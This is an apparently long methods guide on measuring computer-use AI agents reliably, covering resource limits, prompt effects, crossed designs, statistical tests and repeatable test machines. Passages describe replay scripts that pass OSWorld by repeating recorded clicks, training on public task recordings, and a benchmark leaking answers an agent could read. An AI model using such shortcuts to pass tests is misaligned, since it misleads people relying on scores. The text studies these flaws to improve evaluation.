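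An agent in a terminal can usually wait for a slow command to finish, but on a slow desktop, such as the cloud machine where LibreOffice took a minute to open, an agent's last click may seem to have done nothing. A resource shortage too mild to crash anything in a terminal could therefore still mislead an agent that works from screenshots. Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment on a graphical benchmark.

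### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Anthropic proposes setting the guaranteed amount of machine resources and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb short peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

The Terminal-Bench team used the same approach for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than should be needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also ran these calibration experiments.

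Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. This largely prevents server speed from affecting the score, but it also removes any reward for working quickly. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so the agent caused at least part of the delay.

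Testers can now tell from the benchmark's version number what they need to redo after a change. If the first part of the number changes, as it does when the team adjusts an agent's resources, they must run the agents again. If only the second part changes, they can regrade the old runs. If only the third part changes, the old scores remain valid.

### The same click test with a simpler prompt

Test results can vary widely even without a running machine. General Agents' *showdown clicks* (2025) contains 557 screenshots from Apple computers, each with an instruction such as "click on copy icon". The model only has to name a point inside a hidden box around the correct target. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 24.8%, give or take 3.6 points.

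A developer who was training small models to click found this suspiciously low. He ran the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on the same screenshots with his own prompt, and it scored about 50%.

General Agents had offered the model a long list of actions, including scrolling, dragging, typing and waiting. The developer's prompt allowed only a click, stated the size of the picture and asked for the click's position in a short XML format, which he had found worked much better than plain coordinates.

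As in the mouse case, two of the four results needed for a crossed design are missing:

| Model | General Agents' prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | not reported | about 50% |

The small model is unlikely to be better at clicking than the large one, so the change of set-up probably explains the whole gap and perhaps more. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the shorter list of actions, the output format and the stated picture size. The two testers may also have run the models on different software. If the developer chose the format by trying several on these same screenshots, his 50% is somewhat inflated.

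The two prompts also test slightly different abilities. A working agent has to decide whether to click, scroll or type, and the simpler prompt removes that decision. The 50% figure is the better estimate of how well the small model can point at things, but an agent that has to choose among many actions might do worse.

Another of the developer's results compares scores for the same model, which removes the difference in model size. On OSWorld-G, which also tests locating things on the screen, he got 43% from the 3-billion-parameter model, while others had published 27%. The 16-point gap must therefore come from the set-up or, less plausibly, from chance.

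## What replaying recorded actions reveals

Because so many settings can change a score, a tester might fix the machine's entire state, giving every agent the same files, windows, theme and memory in every run. This removes the differences described so far, but it also allows an agent to pass a task by repeating actions that worked before, whatever is on the screen.

### One successful recording per task

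In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built an agent that replays recorded actions without using any input from the screen. For each task, they stored the clicks, taps and keystrokes from one successful run by a leading model, and the agent repeats them in order. The agent contains no model, and its script takes up about one megabyte.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
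|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |

On OSWorld, the half-point difference amounts to about two tasks, so the script and the model did about equally well. On MobileWorld, which tests agents on an Android phone, the script solved about eight more of the 96 tasks than the model, though chance could account for some of that lead.

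The team left out the other 105 MobileWorld tasks. Forty needed online services the team had no credentials for, 57 relied on servers that were unstable on its machines, and 8 shopping tasks failed in every run of every model, apparently because of a fault in the app. Replay probably works better on the remaining 96 tasks than it would have on the full set, because these exclusions removed the least stable parts.

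### Why the script can beat the model

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in each run, and the team records k independent runs. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the team has at least one success to store with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a task always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same effects, replaying a stored successful run will always work. The replay agent's expected success rate on the task therefore equals the source model's pass@k, and the same is true of their averages over the whole benchmark.

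With p = 0.5 and k = 3, the result is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The model has to solve the task from scratch in every run, but the replay agent needs only one success among the three recordings. A model that solves the task half the time therefore produces a replay agent with an 87.5% chance of solving it.

With a single recording run, the two rates are equal. More runs help only on tasks that the model solves sometimes. One success is enough, and if the model solves a task once in 20 runs on average, 45 recording runs give a 90% chance of catching at least one.

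D'Oro and colleagues do not state how many runs they recorded per task. The lead on MobileWorld is what one would expect if they recorded several. The tie on OSWorld could come from a single run per task, or from several runs whose advantage disappeared because some recordings no longer worked.

Repeating the test on an identical machine will not expose a replay agent. Another common measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. For the model in the example, pass^k over three runs is 0.5³, or 12.5%, which correctly shows that the model is unreliable. The recorded script solves the same tasks every time, so it looks perfectly reliable.

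D'Oro and colleagues also object to using pass@k to measure computer-use agents. Researchers introduced pass@k for code generation, where a tester can run several candidate programs separately and keep one that works. A computer-use agent's failed attempt may already have sent a payment or deleted a file, so users care mostly about the first attempt. This is a good objection for someone choosing an agent for office work, but pass@k is still useful to a safety team that wants to know whether an agent can ever complete a harmful task.

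### When a recording stops working

The proof requires the replay to start from the same state as the recording and each action to have the same effect, and a real desktop doesn't guarantee either. If a program loads more slowly during the replay than it did in the recording, the recorded typing goes to the wrong window. One new message in an inbox can move all the others down a row, so a click at the old position opens the wrong message.

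If a stored success works again with probability r, the replay agent's expected success becomes

r × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

In the example, r = 0.8 lowers the script's score from 87.5% to 70%. The script still scores higher than the model as long as r is above 0.5 / 0.875, or about 57%.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about r. The researchers were studying how agents recover from mistakes, and needed action sequences with repeatable results. They replayed each successful sequence three times, waiting ten seconds after each action, and kept only those that succeeded every time. On OSWorld, they kept 1,921 of 2,733 samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,912 of 2,749 from GPT-5.4, about 70% in both cases. Each sample is a run plus one chosen step in it, so the share of tasks with repeatable recordings may differ.

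If 70% of recorded action sequences succeed in all three replays, a single replay works between 70% and 90% of the time. The rate is 70% if the rejected sequences never work, and 90% if each fails only once in three attempts.

Repeatability also depended on which agent produced the actions. Only 227 of 1,277 OSWorld samples from the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B were repeatable. On a Windows benchmark, 85% of Sonnet 4.6's samples were repeatable, but only 47% of GPT-5.4's were. Bang and colleagues do not explain these differences. Perhaps some agents click closer to the edges of buttons or rely more on a window opening at the right moment.

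### Replay that looks at the screen

A script that stores only click positions should fail when the screen size changes. The replay program in *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by storing a small picture of each button, finding that picture in the current screenshot and clicking there. If no match is clear enough, a model locates the button or replans the task.

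The team recorded successful runs of 159 OSWorld tasks at 1920 × 1080 and replayed them at 1600 × 900. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 145 of the replays succeeded (91.2%). This rate is not comparable with a leaderboard score, because the test included only tasks that had already been completed once.

Zhao and colleagues want recurring office work to take fewer tokens and less time, and replay is a sensible way to do that. Median token use per task fell from about 572,000 in the first run to 20,370 in the replay, and median time fell from about four and a half minutes to about two. This would help a company that exports the same report every Monday. But a replayed success is poor evidence of how the agent will do on work it has not seen before, which is what readers of a benchmark score usually want to know.

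### Whether the source model used the screen

The replay experiment shows only that an agent can score 71% on OSWorld without reading every screenshot carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 may still have read them all carefully when it solved the tasks. Someone has to find the right sequence of actions before it can be replayed, and finding it on an unfamiliar task takes the skills that the benchmark tests. D'Oro and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the sequence.

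The concern is more serious when the tasks are familiar. Dong and colleagues warn that public instructions and reference files can enter a model's training data, and that an agent with web access can look up answers during a run. OSWorld's tasks and recordings of whole runs are public. If a new version of an agent was trained on such recordings and the old version was not, the new version could score higher even in a frozen environment without being better at new tasks. The replay results contain no sign that this happened with Opus 4.6, but the experiment could not have detected it.

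A better check is to change the screen and see whether the agent still succeeds. In the OSWorld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about four points when the dock moved and the icons changed. A script with fixed click positions would have missed every icon in the dock. Sonnet 4.6 was evidently using the screenshots to decide where to click, although it could still have memorized the general steps of some tasks.

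### Fixed and varied environments

A fixed environment makes it fair to compare two agents, and restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of the machine) before each run keeps one run from affecting the next. But if each task has only one starting state, an agent can succeed from memory, and testers learn little about how it would do from other states.

Varying the environment tests whether the agent can adapt, but it can also produce impossible tasks. If the payment amount and the account are drawn at random, the task may be to pay $200 from an account that holds $50. Fixed environments contain impossible tasks too, such as OSWorld's battery question, but every agent fails the same ones. If 10% of random combinations are impossible and each agent gets its own draw of 100, one agent could easily get 7 impossible tasks and another 13. Giving both agents the same draw removes this unfairness.

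AI researchers faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when they tested learning programs on Atari video games. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which searches for good sequences of moves and follows the best one it has found. In a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

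Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", which give the game a set chance at each step, 25% in their tests, of repeating the program's previous move instead of making the new one. In the game Asterix, this cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308. The average score of DQN, a program that learns to respond to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. The research software Dopamine (2018) turned sticky actions on by default.

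Randomly repeating actions, as was done on Atari, would cause trouble on a desktop. A repeated click can turn into a double-click, and a repeated press of "Send" might pay a bill twice. Varying only the starting state is safer, but it was not enough on Atari. Machado and colleagues noted that methods like the Brute still did well, because everything after the start remained predictable.

### DigiWorld

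The benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built, DigiWorld, also varies only the start, but in many more ways. It has 15 Android apps made for the purpose, including email, banking, shopping and smart-home apps, and 387 task templates. A template such as "send an amount to a recipient" can vary in four respects:

- the details of the task, such as $50 or $200
- the data in the app, such as 3 contacts or 50
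- the theme, such as light or dark
- the starting screen, such as the home page or the settings

The data, theme and starting screen each have about ten versions. Together with the task details, they give more than 3.2 million combinations, or over 8,000 per template on average.

Software checks the combinations before any agent attempts them. It fills in names and account numbers from the app's data, so a task about a room in the smart-home app refers to a room that exists. It then tests conditions such as whether the balance covers the payment. Finally, it runs the evaluator on the starting state and discards the combination if the task already counts as complete.

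None of these checks carries out the task, so a theme that made a button invisible would presumably pass all three. Running a known correct solution, as the Terminal-Bench team did for its tasks, could catch such a fault, but the solution would have to adapt to thousands of combinations.

The design follows five principles, which D'Oro and colleagues abbreviate as PRISM:

- Privileged verification: the evaluator checks the app's internal data, such as its record of payments.
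- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like real ones.
- Integrity checks: software confirms that each combination is possible, consistent and not already complete.
- Sandboxing: the test needs nothing from outside and can return to any chosen starting state.
- Multifactorial variability: several features of the environment vary independently.

The team graded ten earlier benchmarks and found that none meets all five criteria. It gave OSWorld full marks for three, partial marks for integrity and none for variability. The team was generous in treating OSWorld as self-contained, since some of its tasks rely on live websites.

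### How agents did on DigiWorld

Opus 4.6 solved 45.7% of DigiWorld's tasks, while the replay agent made from its successes solved 6.9%. The replay agent could still open a list of contacts or log out, because those buttons stay in the same place, but it failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering. In the recorded talk *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (AI Engineer, 2026), D'Oro says a little success is expected because some tasks are naturally repeatable. Most of Opus 4.6's successes on DigiWorld must have depended on reading the screen.

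The 6.9% applies only to blind replay. D'Oro and colleagues did not test a program like EchoPath, which finds buttons by their appearance and might do considerably better. They also did not test an agent trained on the same 15 apps, which could learn to navigate their menus even though the names and amounts change.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 scored too close together to establish which was better, once the error bars accounted for differences between tasks and configurations. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind.

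To see which changes mattered, the team compared configurations that differed in only one respect. For Opus 4.6, the success rate shifted by the following amounts on average, in either direction:

| What changed | Average shift in success rate |
|---|---|
| Task details | 18.6 points |
| Data in the app | 17.1 points |
| Theme | 16.1 points |
| Starting screen | 14.4 points |

Much of the variation between configurations is probably noise. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and a tester does two sets of three runs on the same configuration, the two measured success rates will differ by an average of 31 percentage points through chance alone. In a separate calculation for three runs per configuration, D'Oro and colleagues attributed nearly all the variation between configurations to such noise and estimated the standard deviation of the true success rates at about 5 points. In the talk,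 D'Oro calls leading models pretty bad at coping with configuration changes in the worst case, but the 5-point estimate suggests that a typical change matters much less.

Testing this way takes more runs. The team plans 20 for each of the 387 templates, or 7,740 per model, compared with 369 for one pass through OSWorld. DigiWorld also covers only Android apps, so it does not test how an agent handles a mouse or overlapping desktop windows. Extending the approach to desktops would require new applications, evaluators and ways of resetting the machine.

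## Separating the agent's effect from the environment's

In the mouse case, the team changed the agent and the machine's click settings together, so repeating its two tests would not show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

Statistical modelling would not show it either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed leaderboards that lacked many combinations of model and harness. It could partly separate the effects of model and harness because some models had run in several harnesses and some harnesses had run several models. The team's two tests share neither an agent nor a machine, so any split from a statistical model would come from its assumptions. A crossed design adds the two missing tests by running the new agent on the old machine and the old agent on the new one.

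### Four scores instead of two

In the invented test from the section on double-clicks, 30 of the 100 tasks need a double-click. The old agent scores 80 when double-clicks work and 56 when they all fail. Suppose the new agent scores 82 and 74.

| | Double-clicks fail | Double-clicks work | Gain from the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 56 | 80 | +24 |
| New agent | 74 | 82 | +8 |
| Gain from the new agent | +18 | +2 | |

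The team saw only the old agent's score of 56 on the old settings and the new agent's score of 82 on the new ones, and reported a gain of 26 points. The agent's own gain is 18 points on the old settings and 2 on the new ones. The gain is larger on the old settings because double-clicks fail there, and the new agent often presses Enter when that happens. It solves 16 of the 30 double-click tasks on the old settings, where the old agent solves none, and 24 on the new settings.

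Both figures are correct. A customer whose computers still have the old settings can expect 18 more solved tasks, and one whose computers work properly can expect 2 more.

When the effect of one change depends on the other, statisticians call this an interaction. Its size here is

(82 − 80) − (74 − 56) = −16

If the new agent had scored 58 on the faulty machine, the interaction would be zero. The agent would then account for 2 points on either machine, and the settings would account for 24 points with either agent.

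### Dividing the 26 points

When the effects of the agent and the settings interact, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which change is counted first. If the new agent comes first, it adds 18 points and repairing the settings then adds 8. If the repair comes first, it adds 24 points and the new agent then adds 2. The total is 26 points either way, and there is no basis in the four scores for preferring one order.

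One convention is to average them:

- agent: (18 + 2) / 2 = 10
- environment: (24 + 8) / 2 = 16

The average is a good summary when the two figures are close. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) tested two methods of repairing faulty code with each of two models. The better method led by 22.2 points with one model and by 18.5 with the other, so the average of about 20 is fairly close to both. In the mouse case, the average of 10 is far from both 18 and 2. This average is the gain a customer could expect if half of all computers had the faulty settings. If only one in ten did, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 points.

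Researchers with many agents and conditions often report shares of variance instead. The four scores have a mean of 73. The agents' averages (68 and 78) are each 5 points from that mean, and the settings' averages (65 and 81) are each 8 points from it. Adding the two effects to the mean gives a prediction for each score that is still off by 4 points, and this remaining difference is the interaction. The squares of 5, 8 and 4 are 25, 64 and 16, which total 105, so the agent accounts for 24% of the variance, the setting for 61% and the interaction for 15%.

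Readers of such a breakdown should check which factor's share includes the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which crosses models with harnesses, includes it in the harness's share. The same rule would give the settings 76% in the mouse case. Counting the interaction with the agent instead would raise the agent's share from 24% to 39%.

### Crossed comparisons in published tests

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a problem much like the mouse team's. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026 it changed both its set of tasks and its testing software. It also ran three models on both sets of tasks in both systems. For OpenAI's o3, the estimates were:

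| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The two changes together added 25 minutes. The new software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made, the software accounts for about −6 minutes and the tasks for about +31. METR also concluded that the software had a relatively small effect. The estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the 94-minute estimate runs from 49 to 171), so the apparent difference in the software's effect between old and new tasks could be chance.

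In computer-use tests, the effect of a setting can depend on the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three models' choices of words and actions on OSWorld. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by about 20 for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but fell by 20 for a Qwen model. A tester who changed this setting while replacing one of these models with another could therefore see a gain or loss that the new model didn't cause.

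Several studies have crossed models with harnesses, which raises the same problem, and their results differ:

- *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on rules for dealing with bank customers. One Qwen model came first in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and last in one where it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The evidence for an interaction overall was only suggestive (p = 0.07).
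- *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a clear interaction, but not the one its researchers had predicted. They expected weaker models to depend more on the harness, yet the largest gap between harnesses, 28 points, belonged to Claude Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the test.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found almost no effect on the accuracy of two coding models. Only one of six pairs of harnesses differed significantly, by 1.7 points.

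An interaction takes more data to establish than a simple difference, because it combines the errors of four scores. In the mouse case, with 100 tasks and no pairing, its standard error would be about 8.6 points, so even a 16-point interaction would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

Some published results resemble a crossed comparison of two models but aren't one. In the insurance task by Kadu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did much better when the page showed the policy limit again, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded without that help. This resembles the mouse case, in which the old agent needs working double-clicks more than the new one does. But the researchers warn against using these results to rank the models, because the task conditions and configurations also differed.

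### Pairing by task and McNemar's test

Scores usually vary far more between tasks than between agents, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation between solved and failed runs, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Running two agents on the same tasks and comparing their results task by task keeps differences in difficulty from obscuring differences between the agents.

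McNemar's test does this by looking only at tasks whose outcome changed. Let b be the number of gains, which only the new agent solved, and c the number of losses, which only the old agent solved. Tasks that both solved or both failed drop out. If the agents are equally good, gains and losses should be about equally common, and the statistic

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The gains and losses in the mouse case might be as follows:

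| Comparison | Gains | Losses | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent against old, double-clicks work | 9 | 7 | 0.25 |
| New agent against old, double-clicks fail | 21 | 3 | 13.5 |
| New agent on the new settings against old agent on the old settings | 29 | 3 | 21.1 |

On the working machine, the new agent's lead of 9 to 7 is no evidence of an improvement. The team's own comparison, 29 to 3, is far above the cutoff but still confounded. The test shows that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, not whether the agent or the click settings caused it. Of the 29 gains, 24 are on tasks that need a double-click, and the old agent would have solved 20 of those 24 on a working machine.

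The result of 0.25 does not prove that the agents are equally good either. With 16 changed tasks out of 100, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, compared with 5.5 if the agents had attempted different tasks. The true difference could easily be from −6 to +10 points. The team would need about 3,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain.

Comparing scores task by task can reveal a difference even when the intervals for the overall results overlap. The intervals for o3's time horizon on the old tasks overlap almost completely, at 49 to 171 minutes in the old software and 39 to 150 in the new. But when METR compared o3's scores task by task, o3 did significantly better in the old software. So did GPT-4o, but not the other three models in that comparison. If the software had made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more would be significant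 only about 2% of the time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved only if all three of its runs succeed, so their count does not change when a task improves from one success to two. They therefore also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of the change in each task's number of successes. When they clarified the instructions for Kimi K2.5, the net gain of 9 fully solved tasks was not significant, but the increase in successes per task was.

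McNemar's formula is only approximate when few tasks change, so it is better then to use an exact calculation like the earlier one for the clinic bookings that split 13 to 0.

### The order of the runs

Time can still confound a crossed design. Suppose the team tests the old agent in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, and at noon a shopping site adds a CAPTCHA that makes 10 of the 100 tasks impossible. The CAPTCHA alone could lower the new agent's score by up to 10 percentage points.

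The model's own answers may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average score of each set of ten answers, and together moved that average by up to 14% of the full scale.

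Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the provider saves computing power at busy times, but they did not measure server load, and they tested only one problem on one model. In a shorter test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 replied faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed fairly stable over five days. The size of such variation over time in computer-use tests is unknown.

With little extra effort, the team can run all four combinations of agent and settings close together for each task, in random order, restoring the machine before each run. If the CAPTCHA appears at noon, nearly every affected task then fails in all four combinations. The few tasks in progress at noon may favour one combination, but which one is random, so the time of day adds noise and is no longer a confound.

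Alternating the agents is less safe than randomizing their order. If the old agent always goes first, it may wait a minute for LibreOffice's first launch, while the new agent opens the program with its files already loaded. When several machines work in parallel, the team should also assign runs to them at random, so that one agent doesn't always get the slowest machine. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at different times of day and on several days. This makes the average less dependent on one busy afternoon, but the comparison is still confounded if each agent runs on different days.

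### Repeated runs and pass^k

Scores differ from run to run even when the agent, machine and time stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Each of 12 configurations attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output did not make the scores repeatable.

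Ten runs per task also make it possible to estimate how often all of k runs would succeed (pass^k). For a task with c successes in m runs, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. With 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, it is 35/120, or 29%. Simply cubing the success rate of 0.7 gives 34%, which is too high on average. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks.

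In the OSWorld experiments of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. Both the agent and the machine can widen such a gap. Suppose the old agent in the mouse case always solves the same 80 tasks on a working machine, and 24 of them need one double-click. If each double-click now registers half the time and the agent never retries, its average score falls to 56 + 12 = 68, while pass^3, which counts tasks solved in all three runs, falls to 56 + 24 × 0.5³ = 59. An unreliable mouse setting would look like an unreliable agent, so pass^k needs the same crossed comparison as the average.

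### Runs, machines and confidence intervals

Repeating a test on one machine shows how much the agent's results vary there, but not how the agent would do on machines with other themes, files or speeds. D'Oro and colleagues therefore treat variation between runs and variation between environment configurations as separate layers of uncertainty.

A simulation tested how much it matters to leave a layer out. It imitated a test like DigiWorld, with 15 apps, 8 task templates per app, 27 configurations per template and 3 runs of each. Because the true scores were set in advance, it was possible to count how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true score.

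The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded results and measures how much the score varies. If it resamples only the runs, the configurations and task templates stay the same in every sample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
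| Runs, configurations and task templates | about 95% |

These figures depend on how much the layers vary. Based on results from DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 25 points between templates in an app and 5 points between configurations. In another simulation, with standard deviations of 8 and 3 points, redrawing only the runs gave 60% coverage. The full method gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The narrow interval from redrawing only the runs is reasonable for someone who cares only about these particular tasks on this machine.

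The Wald interval, a common formula for the interval around a single success rate, fails for a different reason. If an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 3, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend, runs from 44% to 100%. In their simulation with three runs per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

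For a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to use more machines than to repeat the test on one. Let σ_m be the standard deviation of an agent's true score between machines and σ_r that between runs of the whole test on one machine. With M machines and R runs on each, the standard error of the average score is

√(σ_m² / M + σ_r² / (M × R))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between machines (σ_m) and 1.5 points between runs on the same machine (σ_r). Ten runs on one machine then give a standard error of 3.0 points, while one run on each of ten machines gives 1.1. When two agents share the same machines, changes that affect both equally cancel out, so the error in the comparison depends on how much the gap between the agents varies from machine to machine.

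Adding tasks does not remove this uncertainty either. Hardy and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a benchmark would rank models if testers used other harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, the reliability was 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The estimate is very uncertain because the data covered only two harnesses. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that always runs on one machine.

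### Variation between training runs

If the new agent came from a new training method, the team may also want to know whether the method itself is better. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much luck affects such a result. They trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes on imitation websites, such as failing to stop after placing an order. For each of three mistakes, they trained a copy with each combination of three separate batches of training data and eight random seeds, then measured how often each copy took the right action on stored screens.

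Their published standard deviations imply these shares of the variance:

| Source of variation | Stopping after an order | Clicking the right form field | Clicking the "Remote" filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Unexplained differences between training runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Screens in the test | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Random seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Repeating the evaluation | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

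The batch of data mattered most for the "Remote" filter, the hardest of the three corrections. That 48% is a rough estimate because there were only three batches per mistake. In a separate set of ten training runs for the "Remote" filter, results clustered near 9% and near 80%, so a single run could have made the method look almost useless or very good. An earlier draft of the paper had concluded from 0 successes in 14 that this kind of training could not teach the click at all, but Sahu and Pandey withdrew the claim.

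They also calculated that, with such variation, a method that truly added 7.7 points, an improvement of the size other researchers report, would look harmful in 33% to 44% of comparisons between single training runs. This assumes that other agents vary as much as theirs did on the hard clicks, which is uncertain. A second agent, Fara-7B, learned the same click far more reliably.

The zero for repeating the evaluation applies only to stored screens. In live tests, the server reloaded the model before every run, and the same configuration succeeded in all 5 runs and then in none of the next 5. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.008 for that difference, although the researchers had changed nothing. The results became stable when the researchers stopped reloading the model between runs.

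Someone choosing between two finished agents can ignore variation between training runs. A developer deciding whether to keep a training method needs to train several copies of the agent with that method and several with the alternative, and should test them all under the same conditions.

### A smaller crossed test

On 100 tasks, the full crossed design needs 400 runs and the before-and-after test needs 200, so a common objection is that crossed designs are too expensive. A team limited to 200 runs can still test both agents in both settings on 50 randomly chosen tasks. Using 50 tasks instead of 100 raises the standard error of the agents' difference from about 4.0 to 5.7 points on the working machine and from about 4.6 to 6.4 on the faulty one. This loss of precision is reasonable because the design removes a confound that could be as large as 24 points.

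The number of combinations also doesn't have to grow with the number of settings. If the new machine differs from the old one in twenty ways, the team can treat each machine as one condition and still have only four combinations. The team needs to test the settings separately only if the choice of machine affects the results and the team wants to know why.

A team that has already finished the before-and-after test may want to rerun only the tasks whose outcome changed. In the mouse case, 32 tasks changed, so filling in the two missing combinations takes 64 runs instead of 200. Ignoring random variation between runs, the new agent on the old settings keeps 21 of its 29 gains and still fails the 3 lost tasks. The estimated gain on the old settings is therefore 21 − 3 = 18 points, which is correct.

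The estimate for the new settings is wrong because it misses losses that the old settings hid. Four double-click tasks failed in both original tests, first because of the old settings and then because the new agent made a mistake. The old agent would have solved them on the new settings, but they are not among the 32 tasks that are rerun. Leaving them out lowers the old agent's estimated score on the new settings from 80 to 76 and raises the new agent's estimated gain there from 2 points to 6.

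Chance adds a second bias. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, under either the old or the new settings. On average, 5 tasks will look like gains and 5 like losses. If the team reruns only the gains, using the new agent on the old settings, about half will fail, and the team may wrongly attribute those gains to the new settings.

Sahu and Pandey chose where to add runs in a similar way. In their live tests, each version of the agent first got five runs on each of three websites. They added runs where the trained agent seemed better, until it had 8 successes in 20 against 0 in 15 for the original (p = 0.006), and stopped testing where the two versions tied. They disclose this and argue that more runs on a tie of 0 to 0 would not have changed the conclusion. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so they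 could have missed a small effect on that website. The p-value is also not adjusted for the decision to continue only where the first runs looked promising.

A team can limit both biases with a few rules, written down before the reruns:

- Rerun the losses as well as the gains.
- Add a random sample of the unchanged tasks and weight it up. If the sample is one task in four, each counts as four.
- Run all four combinations afresh, in random order, and leave the original runs out of the estimate. The fresh runs show how many outcomes change by chance, and they keep the new combinations from running weeks after the old ones.

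In the mouse case, this means running 32 changed tasks and 17 of the 68 unchanged ones in all four combinations. That takes 196 runs, only four fewer than completing the two missing combinations on every task. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because the sample would miss all four hidden tasks about 31% of the time. The smaller version saves many more runs when few outcomes change. With 10 changed tasks and a sample of 9 of the other 90, it takes 76 runs.

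If the team already suspects the click settings, a better option is to run the two missing combinations on the 30 tasks that need a double-click, which takes 60 runs. This avoids both selection biases because the team chooses the tasks regardless of their results. The team has to assume that the click settings don't affect the other 70 tasks, but it could check this on a few of them.

The full comparison requires both the old agent and the old machine. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It had run two models on the new tasks in the old software before companies withdrew them. A team that has lost only the old agent can still run the new one on the old settings and measure the 18-point gain there, but it needs a saved copy of the old machine.

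## Building a test environment that can be checked and repeated

Ordinary runs also start from a saved copy of the test machine. Restoring it before each run makes the conditions repeatable, but this also restores any faults in the copy, such as bad click settings. Testers therefore need to check that the machine works, record what happens in each run, and decide in advance what to do with runs that go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent.

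### Restoring the machine and waiting until it is ready

After the snapshot is restored, a script should confirm that nothing remains from the previous run. It can do this by comparing the contents of the settings and task files. Comparing screenshots is not enough because, as Bang and colleagues point out, two machines can look identical while a hidden configuration file differs. Leftovers can raise a score as well as lower it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a programming benchmark that left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

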